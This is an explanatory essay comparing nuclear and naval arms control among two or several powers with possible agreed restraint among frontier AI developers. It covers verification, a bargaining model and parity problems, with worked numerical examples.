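# Nuclear arms control between two powers and among several, as a precedent for AI restraint

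## Nuclear limits, nuclear states and AI developers: the background

Nuclear arms control is agreed restraint between rivals on the number, type, testing or use of nuclear weapons. Its best-known results are agreements between two parties. In *The Past and Future of Bilateral Nuclear Arms Control* (2023), the arms control analyst Amy Woolf counts eight legally binding agreements that the United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, signed between 1972 and 2010. Seven limited the missiles and bombers that deliver nuclear weapons, and one limited defences against missiles. The two stockpiles fell from peaks of more than 31,000 American and 40,000 Soviet warheads to roughly 4,000 usable warheads each.

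No agreement has ever capped the arsenals of three or more nuclear states. Existing multilateral nuclear treaties restrict other things. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of the 1960s banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons gave up the pursuit of them, while the five recognized nuclear-weapon states (the United States, Russia, China, France and the United Kingdom, or P5) accepted an expectation that they would disarm, but no numerical limits. The last bilateral treaty, New START, lapsed in February 2026, leaving no treaty to regulate any nuclear state's arsenal, according to Global Issues' *After New START, Accelerated Nuclear Arms Racing?* (2026). When the American, Russian and Chinese presidents met in Shenzhen that November, they agreed to a dialogue on nuclear risks but set out no steps towards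 limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

The number of parties may explain this record, or it may be that two countries happened to have enormous arsenals to trim and the others did not. Which explanation is right matters to anyone who hopes for similar restraint among the developers of advanced AI, because there are many more than two of them.

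### What states limit, and how they check

A treaty can count two parts of a nuclear weapon: the warhead, which is the explosive device, and the delivery vehicle, the missile or bomber that carries it. New START counted both and allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers.

The effect of an arms agreement depends heavily on what it counts. The agreements of the 1970s capped launchers because they are big and hard to hide. Both sides then fitted several warheads to each missile, which the agreements allowed, and Woolf notes that the number of warheads on long-range missiles kept rising until the mid-1980s.

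States can also limit tests, or agree on behaviour without limiting the weapons themselves. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis, which cut the time for a direct message from hours to minutes. From 1988 they warned each other before test launches of long-range missiles, so that neither would mistake a test for an attack. Steps like these, called confidence-building measures, lower the risk of a misreading without changing either side's capability. They fit the broad idea of arms control that Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin put forward in 1961, which Woolf quotes as "some kind of collaboration with the countries that are potential enemies". In their view, this collaboration may be a formal treaty or a tacit understanding, and its aim is to make war less likely or less destructive, which is a separate goal from disarmament.

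Verification is the means by which parties check that the others keep an agreement. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011), written for the US Congress, describes two basic sources of information:

- National technical means are a state's own monitoring systems, operating from outside the other's territory: mainly photographic satellites, radar and the interception of signals. A state would run these with or without a treaty, since it wants the intelligence anyway.
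- On-site inspection puts foreign or international inspectors inside the inspected state. It happens only because a treaty provides for it.

Under New START, the United States and Russia each declared what weapons they had and where. Inspectors visited bases to check the declarations against the weapons there, and each government promised not to interfere with the other's satellites. In the treaty's first eleven months, American teams made 16 inspections and Russian teams made 17.

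None of this yields certainty, and American governments have not required it. They have called a treaty effectively verifiable if they were confident of detecting a militarily significant violation in time to respond. Smaller violations can go undetected under this standard. Analysts can report that an image is ambiguous, but political leaders decide whether to treat it as cheating.

Monitoring that proves compliance may also reveal secrets that a rival can exploit, a problem known as the transparency–security trade-off. When the US Senate debated New START, critics raised two fears that can both be right: some feared that inspectors would learn too little to catch Russian violations, and others feared that Russian inspectors would learn too much about American forces.

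### The nine arsenals

Nine states have nuclear weapons: the P5 plus India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. The most recent full estimates are in *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) yearbook. The table compares them with SIPRI's figures for January 2020. The usable stockpile excludes retired warheads awaiting dismantling, and deployed warheads are those on missiles or at bases with operational forces.

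| State | All warheads, January 2020 | All warheads, January 2026 | Usable stockpile, January 2026 | Deployed, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 6,375 | 5,420 | 4,400 | 1,796 |
| United States | 5,800 | 5,042 | 3,700 | 1,770 |
| China | 320 | 620 | 620 | 34 |
| France | 290 | 370 | 290 | 280 |
| United Kingdom | 215 | 225 | 225 | 120 |
| India | 150 | 190 | 190 | 12 |
| Pakistan | 160 | 170 | 170 | 0 |
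| Israel | 90 | 90 | 90 | 0 |
| North Korea | 30–40 | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Total | 13,400 (without North Korea) | 12,187 | 9,745 | 4,012 |

Russia and the United States still hold about 83 per cent of the usable warheads. So even now a treaty between those two would cover most of the world's stockpile, and during the Cold War it would have covered more. What has changed is China, whose arsenal has nearly doubled in six years while the Russian and American totals shrank. (France's apparent rise is mostly bookkeeping: the newer estimate adds some 80 retired warheads.)

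The apparent size of China's nuclear force depends on what one counts. China has about a sixth as many usable warheads as the United States, and very few of them are deployed, because it stores nearly all of its warheads apart from their missiles. Yet Kristensen and Korda estimate that China already has more launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles than either Russia or the United States, though it has not filled all of them. A cap on launchers like those of the 1970s would therefore constrain China immediately, while a cap on deployed warheads like New START's would let it deploy more than forty times as many as it does now.

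The growth rate is less certain than the table suggests. The Pentagon's estimate of China's stockpile roughly tripled, from the "low 200s" in 2020 to the low 600s by 2024, while SIPRI's less than doubled. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) explain in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* that they can reach the Pentagon's recent figure only by assigning up to 160 warheads to newly built silos. Their own estimate of 620 therefore includes many warheads made for missiles that China is still bringing into service.

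Forecasts deserve even more doubt. The Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. The US Defense Intelligence Agency projected in 1984 that China would have more than 800 by 1994, which proved far too high. Even if the Pentagon is right, China will have about a quarter as many warheads as Russia or the United States has now, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026).

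Outsiders have to estimate the size of these arsenals because most of the governments publish almost nothing, and the more open ones are publishing less. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), a running tally by the Federation of American Scientists, reports that Britain stopped publishing its operational numbers in 2021, the United States and Russia stopped publishing data on their deployed forces in 2023, and France announced in early 2026 that it would stop too. Anyone negotiating a cap on all nine arsenals would first have to find out what is in them.

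### Why anyone compares this with AI

The comparison between nuclear states and AI developers starts from a race. Suppose two companies each plan to spend three months testing a new AI model for dangerous behaviour before releasing it. If one skips the tests, it gets three months of customers and publicity while the other waits. If neither can see what the other is doing or trusts its word, each has a reason to cut its testing short. Both may then do so, even though they would rather everyone tested than nobody did.

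Jane Vaynman, a former adviser in the US State Department's arms control bureau, argued that if the United States adds warheads, Russia and China will presumably do the same, "and you're back with the same problem that you started with." She made the argument in *Nukes Without Limits?*, a set of expert interviews from the Council on Foreign Relations.

How strongly the pressure affects AI companies is an open empirical question. Developers also have selfish reasons to test, since a dangerous product can hurt its owner, customers may sue, and a public accident could lead to regulation of the whole industry. The argument requires only that each developer does less for safety than all of them would choose together, not that they abandon safety altogether. AI restraint, meaning an agreed limit, pause or safety condition on the development or deployment of advanced AI, is an attempt to let them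 make that choice together.

Verification has drawn the most direct interest of any part of the nuclear record. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) identifies several likely similarities between nuclear and AI verification. In both fields, the rules would have to cover companies as well as governments, inspectors would work around secrets, and a cheater might have the resources of a great power. Both also involve dual-use items, which have peaceful and military uses, and a state would have to account for these across its whole territory. The paper predicted that governments would be less willing to bear the costs of checking for AI than for nuclear weapons, because AI security ranked low among their priorities at the time, though this could change as the dangers became more pressing.

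*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) raises a harder objection. Nuclear verification rests on physical measurements that trained experts can confirm against objective standards. There is no comparable way to detect a harmful outcome from AI before it happens, and research into the inner workings of neural networks has not yet produced evidence that all experts would accept. This objection seems right about any agreement on how a model behaves. It is weaker against an agreement on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, because training takes physical resources such as chips, electricity and buildings. But a limit on compute would repeat the launcher problem, because developers could stay within it and still build more capable models by using better training methods.

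### Two ways to count the parties

A frontier developer is a company or state body that builds AI models at or near the most capable level. Where "near" stops is a judgement, and the order changes from month to month, but in December 2026 most lists would include these:

- United States: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google (through its laboratory Google DeepMind), Meta, and xAI, which is part of SpaceX.
- China: Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Zhipu.
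- France: Mistral.

That makes eleven companies in three states, with ten of them in the United States and China. If we count states, the situation is close to the Cold War arrangement between two powers, but there are more companies than nuclear-armed states. The sorting by country is a little rough, since Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London and an American owner.

The nuclear record offers little experience with the second count. Private firms build American missiles, but the government orders them and decides how many to deploy, so a government that signs a treaty can order fewer. AI companies decide for themselves what to train and when to release it. A treaty between two governments would therefore also require each government to make its own companies comply and to convince the other that it has done so. Companies could also agree among themselves without a treaty, and that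 agreement would be multilateral from the start, even if every signatory were American.

Some developers add a further difficulty by releasing open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. The developer then no longer controls who uses the model or how they modify it, and cannot recall the copies even if it later promises restraint.

### Three questions for every agreement

The same questions come up from the naval treaties of the 1920s to Shenzhen, and the number of parties affects each question differently.

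Two states with satellites and a treaty that admitted inspectors could mostly check each other's compliance. Each further party adds territory to monitor and secrets to protect, and it may have no satellites of its own for monitoring the others.

Good verification helps the parties to a treaty believe each other, but it doesn't guarantee that they will, and mistrust can enlarge an arsenal even when nobody has cheated. Russia suspended its part in New START in 2023 but said it would keep to the central limits, and the United States then had to judge that statement without inspectors on the ground. Michael Elliott, who represented the chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff in the New START talks, told CFR that he expects the loss of inspections to widen intelligence estimates from a narrow figure to a range of possibilities. Commanders who must plan for that range, he said, will "probably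 ask for more stuff".

Terms that every party will accept are harder to find among several states than between two. Even in the bilateral treaties, according to Woolf, the two governments agreed to change their forces only after each had concluded, for its own reasons, that it could do without what it was giving up. Their forces were also at rough parity, or equality, so equal ceilings looked fair to both. Brookings' *The limits of nuclear arithmetic in a tripolar age* argues that three unequal forces offer no such stable point of agreement. Third-party forces, the weapons of states outside an agreement, complicate the sums further. Moscow wants British and French warheads taken into account because both countries are American allies.

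China's position shows that an arms control bargain can fail even when verification and trust are not the first obstacle. AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) observed that a country with some 600 warheads has less reason to accept limits than two countries with more than 5,000 each. A freeze at present levels would legally bind China to a smaller arsenal, while equal ceilings would allow it to build more warheads. An AI developer a year behind its rivals would object to a freeze for much the same reason, and the leader would object, as Washington does, to letting the others catch up.

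## Why a third party changes the problem

Rivals who expect an arms race to leave the balance of forces about where it started could agree to keep that balance and save the expense, but they rarely do. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman (2019) argue that states refuse because of the transparency–security trade-off. They doubt the usual explanation, that each side fears the other will cheat in secret, because a state that wanted to prove its honesty could let inspectors go anywhere.

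### Two states: how much to see, how much to show

Their model has an arming state, B, and a monitoring state, A. In each period A offers B some share of whatever they are quarrelling over, and B decides whether to spend money on new arms. If B's effort succeeds, everyone learns of it at once. If it fails, A may or may not notice that B tried. A can also stop bargaining and respond with war, sanctions or a build-up of its own. Under a deal, B stops arming and A makes more generous offers in return, which end if A catches B cheating. (Only B can arm in the main model, but Coe and Vaynman show in an online appendix that the main results hold when both can.)

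Suppose that B admits no inspectors, so that A relies on its own satellites and spies. A deal is then possible if and only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ[W − V]

where

- τ is the probability that A detects an arming effort that has not yet succeeded;
- λ is the probability that one period's effort succeeds;
- k is what that effort costs B;
- δ, a number below 1, is how much a payoff in the next period is worth now;
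- W is what B can expect to get once it has the new arms;
- V is what B can expect if A catches and punishes it;
- S is the surplus from the deal: the total value of the dispute, minus what A and B would each get if the deal collapsed. It is the most that A can offer B for complying.

The right-hand side is B's temptation to cheat, which is the expected gain from arming minus the cost. The left-hand side is what B stands to lose. B loses the surplus if its effort to arm succeeds, because A then knows about it, or if the effort fails and A detects it.

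As an invented example, let δ = 0.9, λ = 0.2 and k = 0.05. A prize of 1 in every period, discounted at 0.9, is worth 10 in total. Suppose that without a deal A could expect 8.5 of this and B 0.5, and conflict would destroy the rest. Then S = 1 and V = 0.5. If B could expect 4.2 once armed, W − V = 3.7. The temptation is −0.05 + 0.9 × 0.2 × 3.7 = 0.616, and the expected loss is 0.18 + 0.72τ. So the deal holds if τ is at least 0.436 ÷ 0.72, or about 0.61.

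The detection probability A needs is sensitive to the inputs. If B can arm a little faster, so that λ is 0.25, A needs a probability of 0.83. If successful cheating would gain B only 2 instead of 3.7, 0.18 is enough. Coe and Vaynman therefore conclude that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because a few hidden weapons matter much more when the other side has none.

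When A's own monitoring falls short, B can raise τ by admitting inspectors. If inspections revealed nothing except compliance, a deal would always be possible, however strong the temptation, because B could simply open up until cheating was hopeless. The difficulty is that A may learn enough to do better in a war or an arms race than it would by keeping the deal. This sets a separate ceiling on openness:

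1 + δX − k + δ[λW + (1 − λ)V] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

Here X is what A could expect from a conflict with B if it exploited what it had learned from inspections, and V is what B could expect without a deal if it expelled the inspectors and armed openly. The deal has to be worth more to A and B together than X and V combined.

With the same numbers, X can be at most about 8.8. A could already expect 8.5 from conflict without inspections, so inspectors can reveal hardly anything useful before the deal fails. Leaked secrets that keep X below this limit still raise the detection probability required. If inspections raise X to 8.7 and leave B's own prospects unchanged, the surplus shrinks to 0.8, and A needs a detection probability of 0.82 instead of 0.61.

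How hard it is to meet both requirements depends on the weapon and on the state. Plants that produce fissile material, the explosive ingredient of a nuclear weapon, are large, few and slow. Turning that material into weapons is quick, needs little space and could happen at many military bases, so a ban on making weapons would require far more intrusive inspections than a ban on producing the material. A country with a free press and civilian-run plants also has less to lose from inspections than one that keeps its economy, army and internal security secret.

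Coe and Vaynman test the theory on the naval treaties between the world wars, the superpowers' negotiations and Iraq after 1991. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing the inspectors. To be sure that Iraq was hiding nothing, they would have had to search Saddam Hussein's palaces and question the Special Security Office, whose job was both to hide the weapons programmes and to keep Saddam alive. The United States was trying to overthrow him at the time. American officials mostly took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and the invasion followed in 2003.

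The theory fits that case well. It is harder to know how often secrecy is the real obstacle, because officials who dislike an agreement for other reasons can cite the secrets inspectors might see.

### More watchers and more secrets

Coe and Vaynman do not model a third state, so the extension below is an inference from their argument. Part of the extension favours larger agreements.

If a third state, C, joins the deal, B has to consider what C could do with the inspection data as well as what A could do. C might send its own inspectors, get the data from A, or steal it. B can therefore accept less openness than before unless the parties can keep the data separate, but the same level of detection is still needed to deter B from cheating. B's secrets may also be more useful to C than to A. For example, the location of a weakly defended base matters most to a rival that can reach it.

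On the other hand, two states watching B may notice more than one state would. If A and C each have an independent 0.4 chance of detecting an arming effort, at least one of them will detect it with probability 1 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.64. That is just above the 0.61 needed in the example, which neither could reach alone. But this helps A only if C shares what it finds and A believes it.

The number of relationships also grows faster than the number of parties. Among n states there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which means one pair for two states, three for three, ten for five and 36 for all nine nuclear-armed states. The eleven frontier AI developers listed earlier would form 55. Both sides of each pair have to be satisfied that they can see enough of the other without showing too much themselves. Suppose each pair had an 80 per cent chance of reaching such an arrangement, independently of the rest. All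 three pairs among three states would succeed about half the time, and all ten pairs among five states about one time in nine.

The real chances are surely not independent, and some pairs hardly need to watch each other. A shared inspectorate could also replace many of the separate arrangements, since one body would inspect n states. But every party would have to trust it to report violations and keep everything else secret. The UN commission that inspected Iraq was supposed to work like this, but the CIA reportedly got its own people into the inspection teams and used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters.

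Inspections can also seem unfair when arsenals differ in size. Evgeny Buzhinsky, a retired general who once headed the Russian defence ministry's treaty directorate, told David Averre for *Trump's Nuclear Deal has a Three-Body Problem* (2026) that arms control should be "an agreement between equals". He asked whether Russia would have to open its entire arsenal in return for a look at Britain's "three-and-a-half nuclear submarines". Mutual inspections reveal more about a large force than a small one, so the exchange of information is roughly even only when the forces are equal.

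### Why three states cannot all have parity

Suppose the monitoring problem is solved and the parties only have to agree on numbers. Two states can both insist on equality and still agree at any level, whether that is 30,000 warheads each, 1,550, or 300.

Now take three states. A faces B and C as rivals and demands at least as many warheads as the two of them combined. B and C each demand at least as many as A. In symbols:

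a ≥ b + c, b ≥ a, c ≥ a

If B and C each have at least as many weapons as A, together they have at least twice as many. A's demand to match their combined total can then be met only if all three states have none. The same is true if each state demands to match the other two combined. Asking for slightly less doesn't help A, because any demand for more than half of its rivals' combined total leads to the same result, and demanding exactly half amounts to ordinary equality.

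If three rival powers, A, B and C, each start with 1,550 deployed warheads, the New START limit, and A wants to match the other two combined, it has to double its force to 3,100. B and C then each build up to 3,100 to stay level with A, so A needs 6,200. Two more rounds would take A to 24,800. The strategist Andrew Krepinevich described this race in a 2022 essay republished by the Hudson Institute, and expected Russia to want to match its two rivals' combined total as well.

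Governments' actual demands are messier but no easier to reconcile. Brookings describes Washington as unable to accept limits that let Russia and China each match American levels. Moscow and Beijing would refuse limits that hold their combined total below that of the United States, Britain and France. If Washington insisted on matching Russia and China combined, no limits on the three countries, not even zero, would satisfy all of them while Britain and France kept their weapons.

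### Does deterrence require a matching total?

The trap arises only if a country insists on matching its rivals combined. In *Nuclear Strategic Parity in a Tripolar World* (2026), Adam Lowther and Stephen Cimbala recommend that the United States do this by building a force roughly equal to those of China, Russia and North Korea together, and shrinking it if they shrink theirs. Lowther and Cimbala worry less about an attack on the American homeland than about a crisis over Ukraine or Taiwan, in which a president with the smaller arsenal might back down. They accept that Russia and China may each see the build-up as a bid for superiority over it and expand their own forces in response, but they consider an arms race much less harmful than inferiority.

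The main reply is that deterrence does not depend on the totals. A state can deter an attack with fewer weapons than the attacker has, as long as enough of them would survive to make retaliation terrible. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, took this position in 2023, saying that the United States did not need to "outnumber the combined total of our competitors". According to CISSM, the University of Maryland's centre for security studies, he was answering calls for a build-up to that level.

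This reply refutes the strict version of the parity argument, but a third party may still raise the number of warheads a state needs. In 1964 Robert McNamara, then the US defence secretary, estimated that 400 surviving warheads would be enough to destroy the Soviet Union as a functioning society. Krepinevich points out that a state with two rivals would have nothing left to deter the second if it had used its 400 against the first. It would need 800 surviving warheads, and so "arguably" twice the original arsenal.

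The conclusion that the arsenal must double holds only if the share of warheads that survives a first strike cannot rise. Out of 1,550 warheads, about 26 per cent must survive to leave 400, and about 52 per cent to leave 800. A state can raise that share by putting more weapons where an enemy can't find them. Zachary Keck's *America Must Prepare for the Coming Era of Nuclear Tripolarity*, in The National Interest, suggests spare silos, so that an attacker would not know which ones held missiles, and more bases for bombers to disperse to.

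Keck's main answer is submarines. Each American missile submarine carries twenty missiles, and he thinks one or two boats would be more than enough to deter the remaining rival after a nuclear exchange. Two boats carry forty missiles, which would need ten warheads each to reach McNamara's 400, so Keck must have a lower standard of destruction in mind than McNamara did. The lower standard may well be sufficient, since it is hard to imagine a government risking a hundred nuclear explosions. Krepinevich adds that submarines have to return to port eventually, where they are easy targets.

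The choice of targets for retaliation matters even more. The United States forbids its planners to target civilians deliberately, even in reprisal, and aims largely at the enemy's forces. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argue in the Atlantic Council's *US Strategy and Force Posture for an Era of Nuclear Tripolarity* (2023) that Washington should reconsider the ban. In their view, planning to strike only military forces is "a recipe for large nuclear requirements" and probably for a three-way arms race.

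In *The 700 Club*, Jeffrey Lewis (2026) counts 310 deployed Russian land-based intercontinental missiles, and 550 Chinese ones if China fills every launcher. If American planners assigned two warheads to each missile, they would need 1,720 warheads, more than New START allowed, before targeting any submarine bases or bomber fields. Every new Chinese silo would add two more. This calculation is rough, because two warheads per missile is an assumption and some of the launchers are mobile and might escape anyway. A force that has to destroy its rivals' weapons must grow with their combined arsenals, so the parity problem comes back in a milder form. Threatening cities would be cheaper, but many people consider it immoral and some lawyers consider it illegal.

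Several American analysts agree that a nuclear force's ability to survive a first strike matters most, but still want a larger force. The Bulwark's *Is the United States Ready for the Next Nuclear Era?* says the United States must be able to absorb a first strike, retaliate and keep enough in reserve to deter the other rival, and that this will probably take more deployed warheads than New START allowed. Greg Weaver, in a paper for the Atlantic Council, says it may. Neither conclusion means the United States must match Russia and China combined, which would be expensive. Keck cites a 2020 Congressional Budget Office estimate that buying enough missiles, submarines and bombers for 3,000 to 3,500 warheads could cost up to $172 billion, not including the warheads.

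There is also evidence that states often don't try to match their rivals. Matthew Kroenig, in the Atlantic Council's *Arms Racing Under Nuclear Tripolarity* (2022), notes that China was content with a small force for decades while the superpowers built tens of thousands of weapons. France aimed for what it called strict sufficiency, partly to save money. The United States has not tried to match Russia's large stock of short-range nuclear weapons. Kroenig finds that since the Cold War the United States, Russia and China have mostly built for their own reasons, such as replacing old missiles, though he expects China's growth to push the United States towards a larger force.

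Lewis is more worried about a chain reaction. He expects Washington to answer China's build-up first by loading more warheads onto existing missiles and later by adding missiles and bombers, and he expects Moscow to respond in turn. Kroenig's record is reassuring about the past, but in most of his cases a weaker state accepted a gap it couldn't afford to close, so the record is less useful as a guide to a China that can afford to close it.

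### Two against one

A treaty caps each party's arsenal separately, but a state with two rivals worries about their combined arsenals. The Pentagon's 2026 National Defense Strategy warns of a "simultaneity problem", the possibility that adversaries will act together in several regions. According to Averre, the RAND Europe analyst Nicolò Fasola thinks the concern extends to nuclear weapons, since Russia and China do not aim theirs at each other.

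Lowther and Cimbala imagine Russia using small nuclear weapons in Ukraine and China moving on Taiwan while the United States is focused on Europe, after which both strike American forces overseas. They admit that nobody outside the two governments knows how closely Russia and China coordinate their nuclear plans. Keck calls a unified attack inconceivable for the foreseeable future. It would require at least a joint command, and even close allies refuse to share control of nuclear weapons. When the United States pressed Britain and France to put theirs under NATO, Britain kept the final decision for itself and France would not discuss the idea. Russia and China would also each have a good reason to stay out of a nuclear war between the other and the United States and let those two ruin each other.

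Keck seems right about a joint strike, but a third state can be dangerous without plotting with anyone. If China attacked American nuclear forces, the United States would face an intact Russian arsenal with a damaged one. The same logic ought to restrain China, because an attack would use up weapons it might want against Russia. Krepinevich doubts that this restraint would hold in a crisis, when a government that expects an attack within hours is choosing between striking first and being struck. Being struck would leave it weaker against both rivals, so a third power adds to the pressure to strike first.

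The suspicion harms an agreement long before any war, because each government counts the other side's friends. According to Buzhinsky, Russia has to deter the United States, Britain and France; the United States has to deter Russia and China; and China has to deter India and the United States. A treaty that covered all these states would have to include India, which would then raise the question of Pakistan.

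Alignment between parties also removes the advantage of having more watchers. In the example above, A and C together detected B's cheating with probability 0.64. If C is B's partner and keeps quiet about what it finds, A's chance of detecting the cheating falls back to 0.4 and the deal fails.

### Punishing one without releasing all

If one side violates a two-party treaty, the other can build up in response, and only the violator has reason to complain. In a treaty among A, B and C, if B cheats and A responds with a thousand new warheads, those warheads also threaten C, which has kept every promise. C may then feel obliged to build too, so one violation can end the treaty.

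The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties reflects this difficulty in its rule for treaties in which a serious breach by one party "radically changes the position of every party". Any party except the violator may then suspend the treaty "with respect to itself", in whole or in part. The Convention also allows suspension between some parties while the treaty continues among the rest.

That arrangement works for a trade agreement, because a government can raise tariffs on one country and not another. It doesn't work for a cap on warheads, because a state can't have 1,550 warheads against C and 2,550 against B. The state could respond to a violation with weapons that reach only one of its rivals, as Lowther and Cimbala suggest for other reasons, or with sanctions against the violator alone, but intercontinental missiles can reach both rivals.

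So A may hesitate to punish B, and B can foresee this. The worked example assumed that A would respond to every violation it detected, and A needed a detection probability of 0.61 to deter B. If B expects A to leave one detected violation in four unpunished for fear of losing C's cooperation, A needs a probability of 0.81 to deter the same cheating. C may prefer to leave the burden and risk of responding to A, especially if B's new weapons aren't aimed at C.

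## Limits among several powers before 1972

Several powers can limit their arms together. Five powers limited their battleships fifty years before the United States and the Soviet Union first capped their missiles. Three nuclear powers restricted testing in 1963, and almost every country eventually joined the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons.

### Five navies with unequal shares

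The United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty in February 1922, limiting their capital ships (in practice, battleships and battlecruisers). The five powers agreed to scrap many of these ships, build almost no new ones for ten years, and then replace old ones only up to a fixed total tonnage. The figures below come from the treaty's text in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), in Foreign Relations of the United States. The American and British entries each include two new ships that the treaty allowed in exchange for older ones.

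| Power | Capital ships kept | Tonnage kept | Eventual ceiling | Ceiling as share of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 18 | 525,850 | 525,000 | 100% |
| British Empire | 20 | 558,950 | 525,000 | 100% |
| Japan | 10 | 301,320 | 315,000 | 60% |
| France | 10 | 221,170 (metric) | 175,000 | 33% |
| Italy | 10 | 182,800 (metric) | 175,000 | 33% |

Since 1889 Britain had aimed for a navy as strong as the next two combined, a demand that makes parity among three states impossible. In 1922 it settled for equality with the United States alone, because after the First World War it could not afford to outbuild the Americans.

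Japan was harder to satisfy because its planners assumed that an attacking fleet had to be about one and a half times as strong as the defender's to win. By this reckoning, Japan could win a war with 70 per cent of American tonnage, when the American fleet would be 1.43 times the size of its own, but would lose with 60 per cent, when the American fleet would be 1.67 times as large.

Japan's navy minister, Kato Tomosaburo, accepted 60 per cent in return for a freeze on bases in the Pacific, a trade that a history published by the U.S. Naval Institute calls the essential naval bargain. The United States agreed not to add fortifications in the Philippines or Guam, Britain in Hong Kong, and Japan in Formosa and several other island groups. An American fleet would therefore reach Japanese waters after a long voyage and have no strong base nearby for fuel and repairs. The historian Arthur Tiedemann,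 quoted in Arms Control Wonk (2012), concluded that the treaty gave Japan "an unchallengeable control in East Asian waters".

Japan also had the most to fear from an unlimited naval race. Fanning (1994) reports in *Peace and Disarmament* that the navy took 32 per cent of Japan's budget in the 1922 fiscal year, compared with 12 per cent in the United States and 9 per cent in Britain. *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*, from the National WWII Museum, says Kato saw that accepting a limit on his own fleet would shrink the more threatening American one. The Americans knew roughly how much he would concede because their codebreakers were reading Tokyo's cables.

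The ratio still left Japan with only 30 per cent of the combined British and American tonnage. Fanning recounts that the British ambassador in Tokyo thought the Japanese saw the conference as "a secret coalition between Great Britain and the United States".

The bargaining with France went worse. France insisted on 90,000 tons of submarines, and Britain then refused to limit cruisers and destroyers, its main defence against them. The United States might have settled the matter by promising to protect France, but it would not. Because Britain and France could not agree, all five parties remained free to build as many smaller warships as they liked.

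### Counting ships without inspectors

The Washington treaty did not provide for inspectors. Each power had to tell the others when it authorised, laid down and completed a replacement ship, and give the ship's dimensions. Coe and Vaynman argue that the powers could rely on these reports because capital ships took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers would expose a secret battleship long before it was ready to fight. The British Admiralty considered inspection "clearly unnecessary" for checking the number of ships or the size of their guns. A shipyard could hide a few extra tons but not a large excess.

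The same powers discussed limits on armies and air forces but agreed on none. A country with conscription could quickly call up trained men, and a factory that built airliners could switch to bombers. The Allies knew from supervising Germany's disarmament after 1919 that inspectors could deal with these problems, and France wanted inspectors in any agreement on land or air forces.

Britain refused because its stocks of war material had run dangerously low and it depended on other countries not knowing. Under the Locarno Treaty of 1925, Britain had guaranteed France against a German attack, and ministers feared that inspections would show France how little the guarantee was worth. The two-state version of the transparency–security trade-off omits the risk that, when more states are involved, a secret can do damage by reaching an ally.

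This account explains well why the powers did not limit armies, but not why they failed to limit the number of cruisers, which shipyards also built slowly and in plain view.

### The race moves to cruisers

The Washington treaty limited cruisers to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but did not limit their number. American officers wanted cruisers of the maximum size, partly because the United States had so few Pacific bases where smaller ones could refuel. In 1925 the head of the US Navy recommended building them to make up for the bases the treaty had ruled out. The restriction on bases, the concession that had won Japan's signature, therefore added to the pressure for the next naval race.

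Britain wanted 70 cruisers, many of which could be small, to guard its sea routes all over the world. When the Americans, British and Japanese met at Geneva in 1927, without France and Italy, they could not agree on what equality meant. The same total tonnage could go into a few large cruisers or many small ones, and the American and British navies each thought the other's formula put it at a disadvantage.

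The United States, Britain and Japan agreed on heavy-cruiser limits in London in 1930 by delaying some construction as well as limiting the number of ships. The *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, as reproduced by NavWeaps, allowed the United States 18 heavy cruisers, Britain 15 and Japan 12. But the Americans agreed not to finish their last three until 1936, 1937 and 1938. Japan would therefore have about 72 per cent of American heavy-cruiser tonnage in 1935, when the powers were due to negotiate again, and only a little over 60 per cent once the Americans had finished building.

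France would not accept limits on its smaller ships without a promise of military help, which neither Britain nor the United States would give. Italy demanded equality with France, and France refused. France and Italy agreed to the treaty's other parts, including a longer pause in battleship building, but not to its limits on cruisers, destroyers and submarines.

The remaining three therefore had to protect themselves against ships that their treaty did not cover. Article 21 let any of them exceed its limits if it judged that new construction by an outside power threatened its security. The other two could then expand in proportion. In principle, Britain could respond to French submarines by building more destroyers, and the United States and Japan could then build more too, without anyone breaking the treaty.

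The compromise had serious consequences in Tokyo. The prime minister, Hamaguchi Osachi, needed the Emperor's support to get it past the naval chief of staff, Kato Kanji, who wanted a clear 70 per cent in cruisers. A gunman shot Hamaguchi later that year, and he died in 1931. Kato's allies then drove the treaty's supporters out of influential posts in the navy.

By 1934 Japan was demanding the same ceiling as Britain and the United States. *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State* listed "the discontinuance of the ratio system" among Japan's basic aims. Japan invited the other powers to end the Washington treaty jointly and, when they declined, gave notice alone. Under Article XXIII, notice from one power ended the treaty for all five. Japanese delegates walked out of the last naval conference in January 1936, and the limits expired that December.

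According to the U.S. Naval Institute history, the collapse occurred partly because the numbers had become a measure of national status as well as of safety. Unequal nuclear ceilings would carry the same risk today, since a government may come to resent a lower ceiling even if it leaves the country secure.

Monitoring had also become harder. Fanning notes that intelligence services could count battleships, but the 1930 treaty covered several classes of ship with different displacements. By 1933 British and American delegates were suspicious enough of Japan to discuss checks on compliance, but they could not agree on how to punish a violator.

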